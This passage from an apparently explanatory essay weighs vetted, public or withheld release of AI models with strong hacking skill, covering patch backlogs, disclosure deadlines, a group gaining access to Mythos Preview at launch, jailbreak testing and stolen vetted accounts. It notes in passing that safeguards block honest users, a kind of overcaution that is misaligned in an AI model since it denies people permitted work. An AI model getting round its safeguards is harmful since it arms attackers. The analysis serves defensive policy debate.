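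The example optimistically assumes that maintainers patch every flaw they receive. If they could produce only 250 patches a month, users would have installed 500 fixes by the end of the lead, and 92% of the flaws would remain open. That scenario is closer to Anthropic's open-source record. Microsoft's figures on customers who leave critical flaws unfixed for over five months suggest that installation can also take far longer than a month. For those customers, the lead ends before they install any fixes.

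Partners can improve on the arithmetic by fixing the worst flaws first, and attackers won't rediscover every flaw on the first day. But public deadlines make things worse for anyone who patches slowly. *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, will now publish details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists, and will shorten that to 30 days in 2028. This gives a large company a good reason to hurry, but maintainers who can patch only a quarter of what they receive would miss most of their deadlines.

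### Vetted release, public release or no release

People who favor vetted release expect partners to fix the most dangerous flaws during their head start, while misuse stays rare. The scale of Glasswing's discoveries supports this view. VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic also gives it some support, though VulnCheck interprets this as a sign that the flaws weren't very useful to attackers. The evidence against vetted release includes the slow repairs and the fact that a group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

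The main alternative is to release the model to everyone with strong safeguards. If the safeguards work, small firms, maintainers and defenders abroad can use the model without applying, and it refuses attackers' requests. The safeguards seem fairly strong, since outside testers found no serious jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra. They are much worse at letting honest users through, as Anthropic found with its biology blocks. In early June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had built safeguards strong and precise enough to release Mythos-level hacking skill to the public. Within two weeks it was offering Fable 5 to the public anyway, with extra blocks.

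Withholding the model from everyone avoids leaks by partners and gives imitators no answers to train on. It should also reduce attacks as long as nobody else builds an equivalent, but Kimi is strong evidence that this condition won't hold. If Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 to itself, attackers might still have had a similar model by November or soon after, and partners would have fixed nothing with Mythos 5. A developer can still use a withheld model for defense itself. Anthropic and the firms it hires already find more open-source flaws than maintainers can repair, and that work doesn't require giving any partner the model. Few companies, however, would hand over their private code for someone else to search. A developer can also withhold a model temporarily, as OpenAI did when it delayed Astra in August after the model reached critical hacking ability in testing.

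The events of October 2026 haven't settled the argument. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a rush of critical disclosures, including flaws in PHP and GitLab, that strained the people who respond to attacks. He treats that strain partly as a sign that the system was working. Moonshot released Kimi's weights only afterwards, so the disclosures provide little evidence of what attackers will do with the weights.

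A vetting program can be worth running even if some criminals get access. The Conti gang had to pay about double for its Cobalt Strike licence, and a criminal who steals a Daybreak account risks losing it and leaving a record of what he asked for. A provider can't shut off a downloaded copy of Kimi or read its logs. Once a free model is as good as the vetted one, a careful attacker has little reason to use a vetted account, and strict checks on that older model mostly inconvenience honest people. The provider could then relax the rules for the older model and save its strictest vetting for the newest one. OpenAI's Blue tier already works roughly this way, loosening safeguards only on older models.
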